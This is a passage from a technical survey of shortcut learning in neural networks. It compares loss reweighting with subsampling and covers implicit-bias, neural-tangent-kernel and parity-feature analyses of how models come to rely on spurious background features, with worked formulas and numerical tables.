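This noise can change where training ends. An and colleagues analyse a model with one weight and two minima, one for each group. The better minimum belongs to the underrepresented group. If the two groups should count almost equally but the sample contains 19 times as many examples from one as from the other, then by their stability condition, weighted SGD is stable at the better minimum only for learning rates up to about 0.2, compared with about 2 for resampling. In one of their simulations, weighted training started near the better minimum and moved to the worse one within a few steps, while resampled training stayed near the better one.

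Subsampling has little noise but discards data. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) measures the effect of discarding data when the last layer of a network is retrained on examples it cannot separate perfectly. The effect depends on δ, the number of adjustable weights divided by the number of examples. Subsampling to match a class that makes up 5% of the data increases δ tenfold. In the paper's analysis of two Gaussian classes with squared error, the best weighting therefore has a lower worst-class error than subsampling, although the difference disappears as δ approaches zero.

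The best weight is also larger than the ratio of the class sizes. For a minority class with share π, the weight that equalises the two classes' errors is

r + (r − 1)·δ/(2π − δ), where r = (1 − π)/π.

With π = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the weight is 37 instead of 19. If δ is greater than 2π, no weight equalises the errors. The formula is for classes, not groups defined by a shortcut, but it shows that the weight that balances the data may not equalise the trained model's errors.

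### Why weights fade late in training

For a linear model trained with the logistic loss on separable data, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the weights after t steps of gradient descent have the form

w(t) = ŵ·log t + remainder,

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. The first term eventually dominates, but the direction of w(t) approaches that of ŵ only at the rate 1/log t.

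Loss weights affect only the remainder. Once the margins are large, the loss on an example with margin m and weight ω is approximately

ω·exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log ω)).

A weight of 19 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 19, or about 2.94. This matters when margins are around 3, but margins on separable data keep growing indefinitely, so a fixed shift has less and less effect on the direction. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that the direction converges to the same limit for any positive weights, and the weights affect only how fast it gets there.

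Wang, Chatterji and colleagues give a shorter argument for whole-number weights in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021). A weight of 19 is equivalent to 19 copies of the example, and copies do not change the max-margin classifier.

Subsampling can change the max-margin solution, because it may remove the examples that determine the margin. Suppose the core input has size 1 in ten of the 950 majority pictures, and size 2 in the other 940 and in all 50 minority pictures. The ten hard pictures make the max-margin solution w_c = 2/3 and w_s = 1/3, as in the earlier example of geometric skew. A weight of 19 on the minority makes the initial gradient on w_s zero but does not change this solution. With this weight, the exponential loss and gradient descent in infinitesimal steps, the ratio w_s/w_c is about 0.03 at t = 1,000. By t = 1,000,000,000 it has risen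 to 0.27, compared with 0.38 without the weight, and both ratios approach 0.5.

If a random subsample keeps 50 majority pictures instead, there is a 58% chance that it includes none of the ten hard ones. The remaining data is then symmetric, and w_s stays at zero throughout training. If even one hard picture remains, the max-margin solution is the same as before.

The effect of loss weights also fades in experiments with neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish 5,000 small photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but after 1,000 passes through the data they no longer clearly affected the share of images labelled as dogs. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about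 as often as networks with the same weights but different random starts (78%).

When Byrd and Lipton removed part of one class, the networks favoured the other class, and compensating with loss weights did not correct this. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats the photograph experiment and also finds that the effect of the weights fades.

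The early effect can still be useful. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits by step 40 but the two rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. They prove, in a simplified model, that weighting equalises how fast the network learns these distinctions but leaves the end point unchanged. Someone who relies on weights therefore has to decide when to stop training.

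The effect of loss weights can also fade when the weights change during training. Zhai and colleagues consider linear models with more weights than examples, trained with squared error. Each update is a combination of the training inputs, and only one such combination fits all the labels exactly. If the training error reaches zero, the model therefore ends at the same point whatever the loss weights were. They demonstrated this with six images of handwritten digits, on which ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same model.

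*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) gives a theorem that, for a class of neural networks, positive weights do not change the limiting max-margin problem. But if that problem has several solutions, the weights may influence which one the network reaches.

### When weights keep their effect

With the logistic loss, the fading of the loss weights' effect depends on separable data, unlimited growth of the margins and the loss's exponential tail. Xu and colleagues show that if the model cannot separate all the data, the loss weights permanently affect the part of the solution that the inseparable examples determine. A penalty on large model weights keeps the margins from growing indefinitely. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, this penalty restored some of the effect of the loss weights, while dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units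 during training, did not.

Wang and colleagues instead replace the loss's exponential tail with one that falls as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m. A weight of 19 then has the same effect as dividing the margin by 19, since 19/m = 1/(m/19). Unlike a fixed shift, this factor matters just as much when the margins are large, so the limiting classifier depends on the weights.

By the same reasoning, the tail of this loss also makes the effect of imbalance permanent when the examples are not reweighted. In the model with two inputs and α = 0.95, their formula for the limit gives w_s/w_c ≈ 0.45, whereas the logistic loss eventually brings the ratio to zero. A minority weight of 19 brings it to zero for both losses.

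### Why large margins can favour the shortcut

Fading loss weights matter because the max-margin classifier may rely on the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain how this can happen when the core input is noisy and the model has many irrelevant inputs. The model can use the irrelevant inputs to memorise individual training examples, but each memorised example makes the model's weights larger. Relying on the shortcut requires memorising only the minority, so when the minority is small, it needs smaller weights than relying on the noisy core, which requires memorising some fraction of all the examples.

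They prove that this can reverse the outcome of the same weighted training. In a setting with one minority example per 2,000 majority examples, worst-group error is below 25% without irrelevant inputs and at least 67% with enough of them. Subsampling helps because it removes majority examples that a model relying on the core feature would have to memorise.

The argument of Puli and colleagues goes further because it holds even without a noisy core. In the setting described earlier, a model could use only the core, with w_c = 1, so that its squared weights sum to 1. It could instead use a shortcut input of size B together with d inputs of pure noise. A shortcut weight of 1/B gives every majority example a margin of 1 and adds only 1/B² to the sum of squared weights. It also gives each of the k minority examples a margin of −1, which the model has to raise by 2.

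The noise inputs can do this with small weights. Adding a small multiple of each minority example's own noise to the noise weights, with the sign of its label, raises that example's margin in proportion to d, while the side effects on other examples are random and grow only as √d. The added weights have a total squared norm of roughly 4k/d. When d is much larger than k and B is also large, using the shortcut and the noise together requires a smaller norm than using the core alone, so the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut.

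The memorised noise does not help classify new pictures, and Puli and colleagues show that accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. Loss weights cannot prevent this in the long run. In the earlier experiment with α = 0.9, a minority weight of 9 would remove the initial push toward the spurious feature on average, but it would not change the max-margin classifier. Subsampling to equal groups would at least take the data outside the theorem's conditions, which require a small minority.

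The theorem applies to linear models in the limit of long training, so it does not show that every network relies more on the shortcut. However, Puli and colleagues found the same failure in a neural network trained on similar data, with test accuracy below chance.

Their remedy is to change which margins the loss rewards. One version, the σ-damped loss, replaces the output f in the logistic loss with f·(1 − σ(yf/T)), where T is a constant. The loss then falls until the margin reaches about 1.28T, and rises after that. (The paper gives 0.278T, but that is the maximum value of the damped margin, which occurs when the margin is about 1.28T.) Like squared error, this encourages equal margins and so favours the core input. In their tests, the linear model reached nearly perfect accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, and losses of this kind raised the neural network's accuracy to 100%.

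At margin zero, the damped loss still weights every example equally, by 1/4 instead of 1/2. This halves the initial gradients on both w_c and w_s, so the first step still increases the shortcut weight w_s as much relative to w_c as before.

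## A wide network in the kernel approximation

The linear classifier receives the core and spurious features as separate inputs, with one weight for each. A neural network has to compute these features from pixels, and each of its weights may respond to both the bird and the background. For very wide networks, an approximation that tracks the outputs instead of the weights makes the first training step almost as easy to calculate as it is for the linear classifier.

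### How training on one picture moves another

Suppose gradient descent takes one step on a single picture x′. Each weight moves in proportion to ∂f(x′)/∂w, which also changes the output for any other picture x, by approximately

η · K(x, x′) · (pull on x′), where K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂w · ∂f(x′)/∂w

and the sum runs over all the weights. K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures similarity, and it is large when the outputs for two pictures depend on the same weights in the same way.

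In the linear classifier with a spurious input of size B, the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are the inputs, so K = c·c′ + B²·s·s′. A gradient step on an image of a duck on a lake moves the output for another duck on a lake in proportion to 1 + B², and the output for a duck in a wood in proportion to 1 − B². If B is greater than 1, the step moves the output for the duck in the wood toward "landbird".

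In most networks K changes during training. As the width goes to infinity, with suitably scaled random starting weights, K approaches a fixed function that depends neither on the random draw nor on the training time. For gradient descent in infinitesimal steps, the output for x then changes at the rate

(1/n) · Σ K(x, x_i) · (pull on x_i).

### How fast the core and the shortcut grow

Fazla and Hashemi use this equation to calculate how fast a wide network starts to learn each feature. They again take starting outputs that are symmetric about zero, so the average pull is 1/2. They also assume that the network is the sum of two subnetworks with no weights in common, one that processes only the bird and one that processes only the background. The kernel then splits into two parts, which they take to be

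K_c = β_c·y·y′ and K_s = β_s·s·s′.

The constants β_c and β_s are the strengths of the two features. A kernel of this form has rank one, meaning a single pattern across the dataset describes it completely. All waterbirds are equally similar to each other, and all water backgrounds count as the same.

Putting K_s into the equation gives the initial growth of the spurious part of the output, averaged over random starting weights:

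(1/n) · Σ β_s·s·s_i · (y_i/2) = β_s(2α − 1)/2 · s.

The core part grows at rate (β_c/2)y, so the network learns the shortcut faster than the core when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. Setting β_c = 1 and β_s = B² gives the linear classifier's condition, B²(2α − 1) > 1.

The table shows the rates for a shortcut four times as strong as the core (β_c = 1, β_s = 4).

| Majority fraction α | Core rate | Spurious rate | Growth of majority margin | Growth of minority margin |
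|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.550 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.950 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | −1.3 |

When the majority fraction α is above 0.625, predictions on minority pictures get worse at first. At α = 0.95, the majority fraction of Waterbirds, a shortcut only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature would cause this. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), an earlier kernel analysis, describes a similar trade-off between how predictive a feature is and how available it is to the network.

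Fazla and Hashemi tested their condition on a linear model with inputs β_c·y and β_s·s, and report that the behaviour of the minority loss changes where β_s(2α − 1) = β_c. But scaling an input by β multiplies its kernel by β², so by the theorem the boundary in that model is β_s²(2α − 1) = β_c². At α = 0.75, the shortcut input then has to be 1.41 times as large as the core input, rather than twice as large as the reported condition implies.

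The separate subnetworks are a strong assumption, because an ordinary network processes the whole picture at once. Its kernel can contain a third term, proportional to the product of bird and background, y·s·y′·s′. At the first step, this term's contribution is proportional to the average of y·(ys), which equals the average of s. That average is zero when all four combinations of bird and background are equally common, so the first-step cancellation does not require separate subnetworks.

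The rank-one core kernel is harder to justify because it treats all waterbirds as interchangeable from the start, so the network has nothing to learn about what a waterbird looks like.

### Squared loss

*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same rates without separate subnetworks. The network has two layers, both trained with squared loss. Each picture is the sum of a core vector v_c, a spurious vector v_s and random noise, and all the feature vectors are orthogonal. The proof relies on an earlier result that such a network stays close to a linear model early in training, provided the width and the number of examples grow fast enough with the input dimension d.

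They prove that the contribution of a background to the output grows with the number of steps, in proportion to

‖v_s‖² · (n_same − n_other)/n,

where n_same and n_other count the examples with that background in the class under consideration and in the other class. The core contribution grows in proportion to ‖v_c‖² · n_class/n. With two classes of equal size and two backgrounds, the fractions are (2α − 1)/2 and 1/2. The shortcut therefore grows faster when ‖v_s‖²(2α − 1) > ‖v_c‖², which is the earlier condition with squared lengths as the strengths.

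Both formulas have error terms that shrink as a power of d, so at α = 1/2 the theorem shows that the shortcut's contribution is small, not that it is zero. The theorem also covers only a limited number of early steps.

A second theorem of Yang and colleagues applies somewhat later in training, when the approximating linear model has converged. The output on majority examples then depends almost entirely on the background, provided that the classes are equal in size, the minority is a vanishing share of the data, and the background is much less noisy relative to its magnitude than the bird. In their experiment with coloured handwritten digits, colour almost completely determined the output of a small convolutional network up to the second pass through the data.

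With a fixed kernel and squared loss, the whole course of training can be solved exactly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses this solution to study shortcuts. The kernel's values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix, and the network learns each eigenvector of this matrix at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. In the rank-one model at α = 1/2, the list of labels and the list of backgrounds are orthogonal eigenvectors, with eigenvalues n·β_c and n·β_s respectively. A strong shortcut therefore has a large eigenvalue even when the data are balanced. The network could learn the background pattern quickly, but the labels have no component along that eigenvector.

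At α = 0.95 with equal strengths, one eigenvector contains the labels of the majority pictures and zeros for the rest, and the other contains the labels of the minority pictures and zeros for the rest. The network fits the majority 19 times as fast as the minority.

Lim and colleagues find a similar difference in speed for linear networks trained on clusters of examples, and show that its effects can remain after training if the examples within a cluster vary. Suppose the cluster centres are orthogonal unit vectors, and the examples scatter around them with variance v in every direction. If a cluster holds a share π of the data, the trained weight along its centre has size π/(v + π). With v = 0.1, this is 0.83 for a cluster with 47.5% of the data and 0.20 for one with 2.5%. With v = 0, both weights are 1.

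Squared error discourages large margins, so the preference for large margins that Puli and colleagues identified cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning.

### Pictures with stronger and weaker backgrounds

A wide lake in full sun is a stronger signal than a strip of pond behind reeds. Fazla and Hashemi allow for this by giving each example i its own core strength C_i and spurious strength B_i, so that the kernels become C_i·C_j·y_i·y_j and B_i·B_j·s_i·s_j. (If all strengths are equal, the earlier β_s is B².) The spurious part of the output for picture k now starts to grow at the rate

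B_k·s_k · (Σ_maj B_i − Σ_min B_i)/(2n).

The sums of the strengths in the two groups replace the counts, so the contributions of two equally large groups may not cancel. If 50 majority pictures have strength 1.5 and 50 minority pictures have strength 1, the sums are 75 and 50. The factor after B_k·s_k is then 25/200 = 0.125, the same as when every picture has strength 1 and α = 0.625.

The two sums can also cancel when the counts are unequal. With 60 majority pictures of strength 1 and 40 minority pictures of strength 1.5, both sums are 60. If the minority strength is 2 instead, the minority sum is 80, and the first push is away from the shortcut even though α = 0.6. This is a counterexample to the paper's statement that a majority above one half makes the difference between the sums positive.

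The formula also gives different results for different pictures within the minority group. When the overall push favours the shortcut, the network's prediction on a minority picture gets worse at first only if the background is strong enough relative to the bird. The prediction for a duck in a faintly visible wood may improve from the first step, while the prediction for a duck in front of a bright green forest gets worse.

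### A push that returns at second order

Matching the sums removes the initial push, but it may come back once the network has begun to learn the core feature, as in the earlier example where the core input was noisier in the majority. Fazla and Hashemi calculate the initial acceleration of the outputs, which describes how the push starts to change. When the two sums of spurious strengths are equal, the acceleration of the spurious part for picture k is

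−B_k·s_k · (Σ C_i) · (Σ_maj C_i·B_i − Σ_min C_i·B_i)/(8n²).

The last bracket compares how core and spurious strengths are paired in the two groups. Suppose each of these four kinds of picture makes up a quarter of the data:

| Group | Clear bird (C = 2) | Unclear bird (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Faint background (B = 1) | Vivid background (B = 2) |
| Minority | Vivid background (B = 2) | Faint background (B = 1) |

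The majority and minority groups have the same number of pictures, the same average core strength and the same average spurious strength, so the first push toward the shortcut is zero. But the average product C·B is 2 in the majority and 2.5 in the minority, so the acceleration toward the shortcut is about 0.047·B_k·s_k.

The linear classifier with these inputs shows why. One step with η = 1 raises w_c to 0.75 and leaves w_s at zero. The pull falls to 0.18 on pictures with a clear bird and to 0.32 on the others. Pictures with vivid backgrounds have the clear birds in the minority and the less clear ones in the majority, so their pull is 0.18 in the minority and 0.32 in the majority. The second step therefore raises w_s by 0.035. With the opposite pairing of birds and backgrounds, it would lower w_s by 0.035.

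In this example, the model's relative reliance on the spurious feature is temporary. The max-margin classifier has w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, so the ratio w_s/w_c slowly approaches zero as training continues.

If all pictures have the same strengths, the acceleration of the spurious part contains the factor 2α − 1, so balance makes the acceleration zero too. A second shortcut can still make it nonzero, but doesn't affect the initial growth rate. Fazla and Hashemi show that with several shortcuts, each starts to grow at its own rate, β_m(2α_m − 1)/2, which is zero for a balanced shortcut regardless of the others.

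Suppose water is balanced across the two classes, but a blue tint is more common both in pictures of waterbirds and in pictures with water. The first gradient step teaches the network to associate blue with waterbirds, which raises its outputs on water pictures of both landbirds and waterbirds. The second step compensates by associating water with landbirds.

### Random starting weights

The rates so far are averages over random starting weights. In a single network with small outputs, the pull on a picture's output is approximately y/2 − h/4, where h is the starting output, so the push along the spurious feature is proportional to

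(1/2)·E[ys] − (1/4)·E[s·h].

When the data is balanced, only the last term remains. It measures how much the untrained network's average output differs between backgrounds. If the starting outputs average 0.1 on water and −0.1 on land, the push is −0.025, a twentieth in size of the core push of 0.5 for features of unit strength. The negative sign means that the push reduces the initial difference.

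The size of the lean depends partly on the scale of the inputs. For a standard initialisation, Fazla and Hashemi calculate that the starting output has variance ‖x‖²/d, where d is the number of input values. They scale each picture to length 1, so with 50,000 input values the outputs have a standard deviation of only 0.004. If each input value has a variance of about 1, the standard deviation of the outputs is also about 1, and individual pulls can differ considerably from 1/2. Averaging over many pictures does not necessarily remove the lean, because a network tends to give similar pictures similar starting outputs.

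Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by creating hidden units in pairs, with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. The two units' contributions cancel, so even a single network starts with an output of exactly zero for every picture.

### Mirrored data

Groups of equal size can still differ in other ways. Mirrored data removes these differences because each example also appears with its spurious feature flipped and everything else unchanged. Every majority picture then has a minority counterpart with the same C_i and B_i, so the sums of the strengths and the sums of their products are equal across the two groups.

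For the linear classifier, the reflection argument showed that a spurious weight of zero stays at zero if the training data is balanced. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) shows more generally that a neural network that starts exactly symmetric stays symmetric if its training data has the same symmetry. Random weights almost never make a network exactly symmetric, but the distribution they are drawn from can be symmetric.

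*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) uses this to prove that the output of infinitely wide networks, averaged over their starting weights, has the symmetry of the data. The proof for squared loss has three steps. Applying the same flip to both inputs does not change the kernel. Flipping every picture in a mirrored training set only reorders the set. A picture and its twin have the same label, so the reordering does not affect the average prediction. The result holds at every moment of training and for every input, including pictures unlike any in the training set.

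Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, show that neither infinite width nor squared loss is necessary. Any fully connected network that receives s as an input has a partner with the same starting weights, except that the weights leaving s have the opposite sign. The partner's output on a flipped example equals the original network's output on the unflipped one.

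Gaussian initialisation makes a network and its mirrored partner equally likely, and gradient descent on mirrored data keeps them mirror images. Flipping the spurious feature therefore never changes the average of their outputs. With stochastic gradient descent and random flips, the same holds if we also average over the batches. The argument fails if the groups merely have equal counts, because the partner would have to train on a flipped version of the training set to remain a mirror image.

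The average is a poor guide to any one network. One network may have learned to associate water with waterbirds and its partner to associate water with landbirds, and the two errors cancel only in the average.

Gerken and Kessel compared individual networks with large ensembles at predicting the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of spins, which stays the same when the grid turns by 90 degrees. They trained on all four rotations and tested on inputs far outside the training range. The predictions of individual networks varied between rotations by 82% of a typical energy, while the ensemble averages varied by about 0.8%.

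The exact result also depends on the architecture. Nordenfors and Flinth trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on randomly rotated handwritten digits and tested them on photographs. When the filters had a symmetric shape, an average of 3.89 of a photograph's four rotations got the same prediction as the unrotated photograph. When the filters had an asymmetric shape, which violates a condition of the theorem, the average was 3.66.

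Training many networks takes a lot of compute, so Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, average the weights that one network passes through late in training. They show that, for wide, well-trained networks, this brings the network closer to symmetry than the general improvement from averaging would explain.

The theorems require a flip that preserves lengths and can be undone. Swapping the red and green channels of an image meets both conditions, so the theorems cover digits whose colour is the shortcut. They do not cover replacing a lake with a forest, because the lake picture does not determine which forest should appear.

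*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) approximates mirrored data for photographs. The method trains a detector on 287 hand-labelled Waterbirds images to separate birds from backgrounds, fills the holes the birds leave, and pastes each bird onto randomly chosen backgrounds during training.

Background swapping works even without any minority pictures, when loss weighting has no minority examples to upweight. When trained only on majority pictures, a standard network reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, group DRO reached 27.6%, and background swapping reached 92.2%. These networks were pretrained on other images, so the theorems' assumption of a symmetric random start does not hold for them either.

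LaBonte and Muthukumar note that Yang and colleagues' analysis uses an approximation similar to the NTK, and that neural networks have a major advantage over kernel methods because they can learn features from data. With a fixed kernel, the strengths of the bird and the background stay the same throughout training. In a network of ordinary width, the hidden units can change what they respond to, so early updates toward the shortcut may alter the features themselves.

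## Parity features: how much imbalance lets the shortcut win

Under the kernel condition, the shortcut initially outpaces the core if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, for given feature strengths β_s and β_c. If both features are parities, the number of inputs in each feature determines its strength. This gives a formula for the imbalance needed to put the shortcut ahead, which can be very small.

### Why parities are hard to learn

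The parity of a set of inputs, each +1 or −1, is their product, which is +1 when an even number of them are −1. Flipping any one input flips the parity, so if the inputs are random, knowing all but one of them gives no information about the product.

Suppose the label is the parity of k out of n random inputs, and a learner has to find out which k. A guess with even one wrong input has zero correlation with the label, so the learner can't tell when it is close. The number of possible guesses also grows quickly with k, from 5,050 pairs of 101 inputs to about 4.1 million sets of four. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that a learner that sees only noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent typically does, needs on the order of n^k of them. If the labels contain no errors, though, solving a system of linear equations finds the right inputs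 quickly.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities of k inputs out of n, with k between two and four and n at most 30. The networks could learn these parities in a number of steps that grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. No fixed kernel of modest size can represent all such parities, so the networks must have learned the features during training.

### A dataset with two parities

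In Qiu and colleagues' dataset, each example is a string of n inputs. The label is P_c, the parity of c core inputs, and the shortcut is P_s, the parity of s spurious inputs. (In this section, c and s are numbers of inputs.) The remaining inputs are irrelevant. With probability α, the generator draws a random string in which the two parities agree, and otherwise it draws one in which they disagree. The paper writes λ for α.

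Compared with uniformly random strings, majority strings are 2α times as common and minority strings 2(1 − α) times as common. The factor 1 + (2α − 1)·P_c·P_s covers both cases. Since y = P_c and the square of P_c is 1, any quantity g that depends on the inputs satisfies

E[y·g] = E₀[P_c·g] + (2α − 1)·E₀[P_s·g],

where E₀ is the average over uniformly random strings. Qiu and colleagues prove this for products of inputs.

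Suppose all outputs start at zero, and let g be the change in the output per unit change in some weight. The first update to that weight is proportional to E[y·g]. The first training step is therefore the step for learning the core parity alone, plus 2α − 1 times the step for learning the shortcut parity alone. When the data is balanced, α = 1/2, so the second term is zero for every weight in any architecture.

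### The signal on each input

The size of each part depends on the network. Qiu and colleagues analyse one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. A unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all +1 is active when most inputs are +1, and slightly raising its weight on input j then changes the output by x_j times the increase. The pushes therefore depend on how a majority vote of the inputs correlates with parities.

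The Fourier coefficient ξ_k of the majority function is the average, over uniformly random strings, of the majority vote times the product of k inputs. For 101 inputs, ξ_1 is 0.0796, so the vote agrees with any given input about 54% of the time.

Multiplying P_c by a core input x_j cancels that input and leaves the product of the other c − 1. Multiplying P_c by any other input produces a product of c + 1 inputs. The same applies to P_s, so the pushes are as follows. (The paper uses twice the logistic loss, so the pull at zero has size 1.)

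| Input | Initial push on its weight |
|---|---|
| Core | (1/2)·ξ_{c−1} + (α − 1/2)·ξ_{s+1} |
| Spurious | (1/2)·ξ_{c+1} + (α − 1/2)·ξ_{s−1} |
| Irrelevant | (1/2)·ξ_{c+1} + (α − 1/2)·ξ_{s+1} |

To find the right inputs, the network has to distinguish them from the irrelevant ones. Lemma 1 of Qiu and colleagues therefore subtracts the push on an irrelevant input, which leaves

- a spurious signal of (α − 1/2)(ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1}),
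- a core signal of (1/2)(ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1}).

When the training data is balanced, the spurious signal is exactly zero. In the first step, the weights on the spurious inputs still move, but only as much as the weights on the irrelevant inputs.

### The threshold

Barak and colleagues give the exact coefficients for odd n. They are zero for even k. For odd k they alternate in sign and shrink according to

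|ξ_{k+1}| = (k − 1)/(n − k) · |ξ_{k−1}|, with k even.

For n = 101, a shortcut of two inputs and a core of four, ξ_1 = 0.0796, ξ_3 = −0.00080 and ξ_5 = 0.000025. The spurious signal is (α − 1/2) × 0.0804, and the core signal is −0.00041. Because the core signal is negative, this unit lowers its core weights relative to the irrelevant ones, while a unit with outgoing weight −1 raises them. Both directions are useful because flipping every input of an even parity leaves its value unchanged, so only the sizes of the two signals matter.

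| Majority fraction α | Size of spurious signal | Size of core signal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 0.00041 | 0 |
| 0.505 | 0.00040 | 0.00041 | 0.97 |
| 0.510 | 0.00080 | 0.00041 | 1.9 |
| 0.550 | 0.0040 | 0.00041 | 9.7 |
| 0.900 | 0.032 | 0.00041 | 78 |

The signals are equal when the imbalance, 2α − 1, is exactly 1/97, or α ≈ 0.5052. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, that is about 5,052 in the majority and 4,948 in the minority. The two-input shortcut behaves like a spurious input of size B ≈ 9.8 in the linear classifier, where the threshold was B²(2α − 1) = 1.

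For other even values of s and c, the same relation between coefficients gives the threshold imbalance as a product of (c − s)/2 factors:

(s − 1)/(n − s − 2) × (s + 1)/(n − s − 4) × … × (c − 3)/(n − c).

When n is much larger than c, each factor is of order 1/n, so the threshold is of order n^(−(c−s)/2). For every two inputs the core has beyond the shortcut, the necessary imbalance shrinks by a factor of roughly n.

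| Inputs n | Shortcut s | Core c | Threshold imbalance | Threshold α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | 4 | 0.059 | 0.529 |
| 101 | 2 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| 1,001 | 2 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 101 | 4 | 6 | 0.032 | 0.516 |
| 101 | 2 | 6 | 0.0003 | 0.5002 |

These signals are averages over the whole distribution, and training on a sample adds noise. With n = 101, s = 2, c = 4 and α = 0.9, the spurious signal equals the noise on a single weight at about 480 examples, while the core signal needs about 2.9 million to do so. This is consistent with a result that *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes, in which a variant of SGD learns a parity of k inputs with batches of roughly n^(k−1) examples. The chance imbalance of 0.01 calculated earlier for 10,000 examples is about the threshold, but at that sample size the noise is larger than both signals.

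### How much depends on the starting weights

The calculation relies on an unusual initialisation. Every hidden weight starts at +1 or −1, and the units come in cancelling pairs like those of Yang and colleagues, so the outputs start at zero. Random signs change the direction of the push from unit to unit but not the sizes of the coefficients. Odd parities are a problem for this scheme because the core signal is zero when the core has three or five inputs. Barak and colleagues found that networks with ordinary random weights do learn three-input parities.

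The threshold formula also gives a strange answer for very large cores. With n = 101, s = 2 and c = 100, its factors multiply to 1, so a two-input shortcut would need α = 1 to match a core of 100 inputs, because a majority vote correlates as strongly with parities of nearly all the inputs as with parities of very few. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) shows that the effect is real but depends on the initialisation. SGD can learn parities of almost all the inputs when the weights start at ±1, but gradient descent with limited precision and a simpler loss cannot learn them when the weights start as Gaussian.

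Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain the difference by proving that, for Gaussian weights, the coefficients are typically exponentially small in the number of inputs in the parity. A large core would then have a far weaker signal than the formula predicts, and a small shortcut would need far less imbalance to beat it.

For small parities, the formula is probably a better guide than Shoshani and Shamir's bound on the average squared coefficient, 6·exp(−k/4), which is too loose to be informative for k = 4. In experiments, Barak and colleagues found that the gap between relevant and irrelevant inputs was within a small constant factor of the gap for the majority function, but they have no proof of this for ordinary random weights.

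### From the first step to a learned shortcut

A larger first signal does not by itself prove that the network learns the shortcut first, so Qiu and colleagues adapt a layer-wise training procedure from Barak and colleagues. One large step changes the hidden weights, a filter sets those with small gradients to zero, and training then changes only the output weights. If the shortcut is much simpler than the core, this network learns the shortcut parity to any desired accuracy, given enough hidden units and examples.

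The informal version of the theorem puts the number of examples at n^O(s)/α. This cannot be right near balance, where the spurious signal vanishes but the formula stays finite. In the formal version, this number scales with the inverse square of the gap between the gradients on spurious and core inputs.

The procedure removes the core weights and then freezes the hidden layer, so it cannot show whether the core feature would emerge later. LaBonte and Muthukumar call the layer-wise training a limitation. Their own proof that the shortcut still dominates after as much training as the core feature would need on its own, when the minority is vanishingly small, is for ordinary SGD, with a core feature that depends on two inputs and a shortcut that depends on one.

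### How a learned shortcut slows the core

Qiu and colleagues analyse the next stage separately. Suppose one part of the network has learned the shortcut and settled at log(α/(1 − α)), the same value as in the linear classifier, while the rest still outputs almost zero. The gradient then weights each majority example by 1 − α and each minority example by α. Multiplying these weights by the group shares, α and 1 − α, gives α(1 − α) for both groups.

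Both groups pull in the same direction along the core feature, so their contributions add up to 2α(1 − α). Without the shortcut the total would be 1/2. The core gradient is therefore smaller by a factor of

4α(1 − α),

which is 0.96 at α = 0.6, 0.64 at α = 0.8, 0.36 at α = 0.9 and 0.04 at α = 0.99. Along the shortcut, the two contributions cancel. The rest of the network thus trains as if the data were balanced, only more slowly.

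The slowdown eases as the network learns the core. Once the core margin is large, the formulas of Qiu and colleagues imply a slowdown factor of 2√(α(1 − α)), or 0.6 at α = 0.9. The best size for the shortcut's contribution also falls to half its earlier value, the same limit as for the linear classifier. Qiu and colleagues state that it falls to zero, but minimising their loss formula gives half. Keeping some of the shortcut therefore still lowers the loss, even after the network has learned the core thoroughly.

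### What happened in trained networks

To test these predictions, Qiu and colleagues trained all the weights of two-layer networks with 100 hidden units, starting from ordinary random weights and using 64 new examples in each batch. They defined core correlation as the average, on balanced data, of the core parity times the sign of the network's output. They mainly measured how long the networks took to reach a core correlation of 0.95, which corresponds to 97.5% accuracy, and they repeated each setting 30 times.

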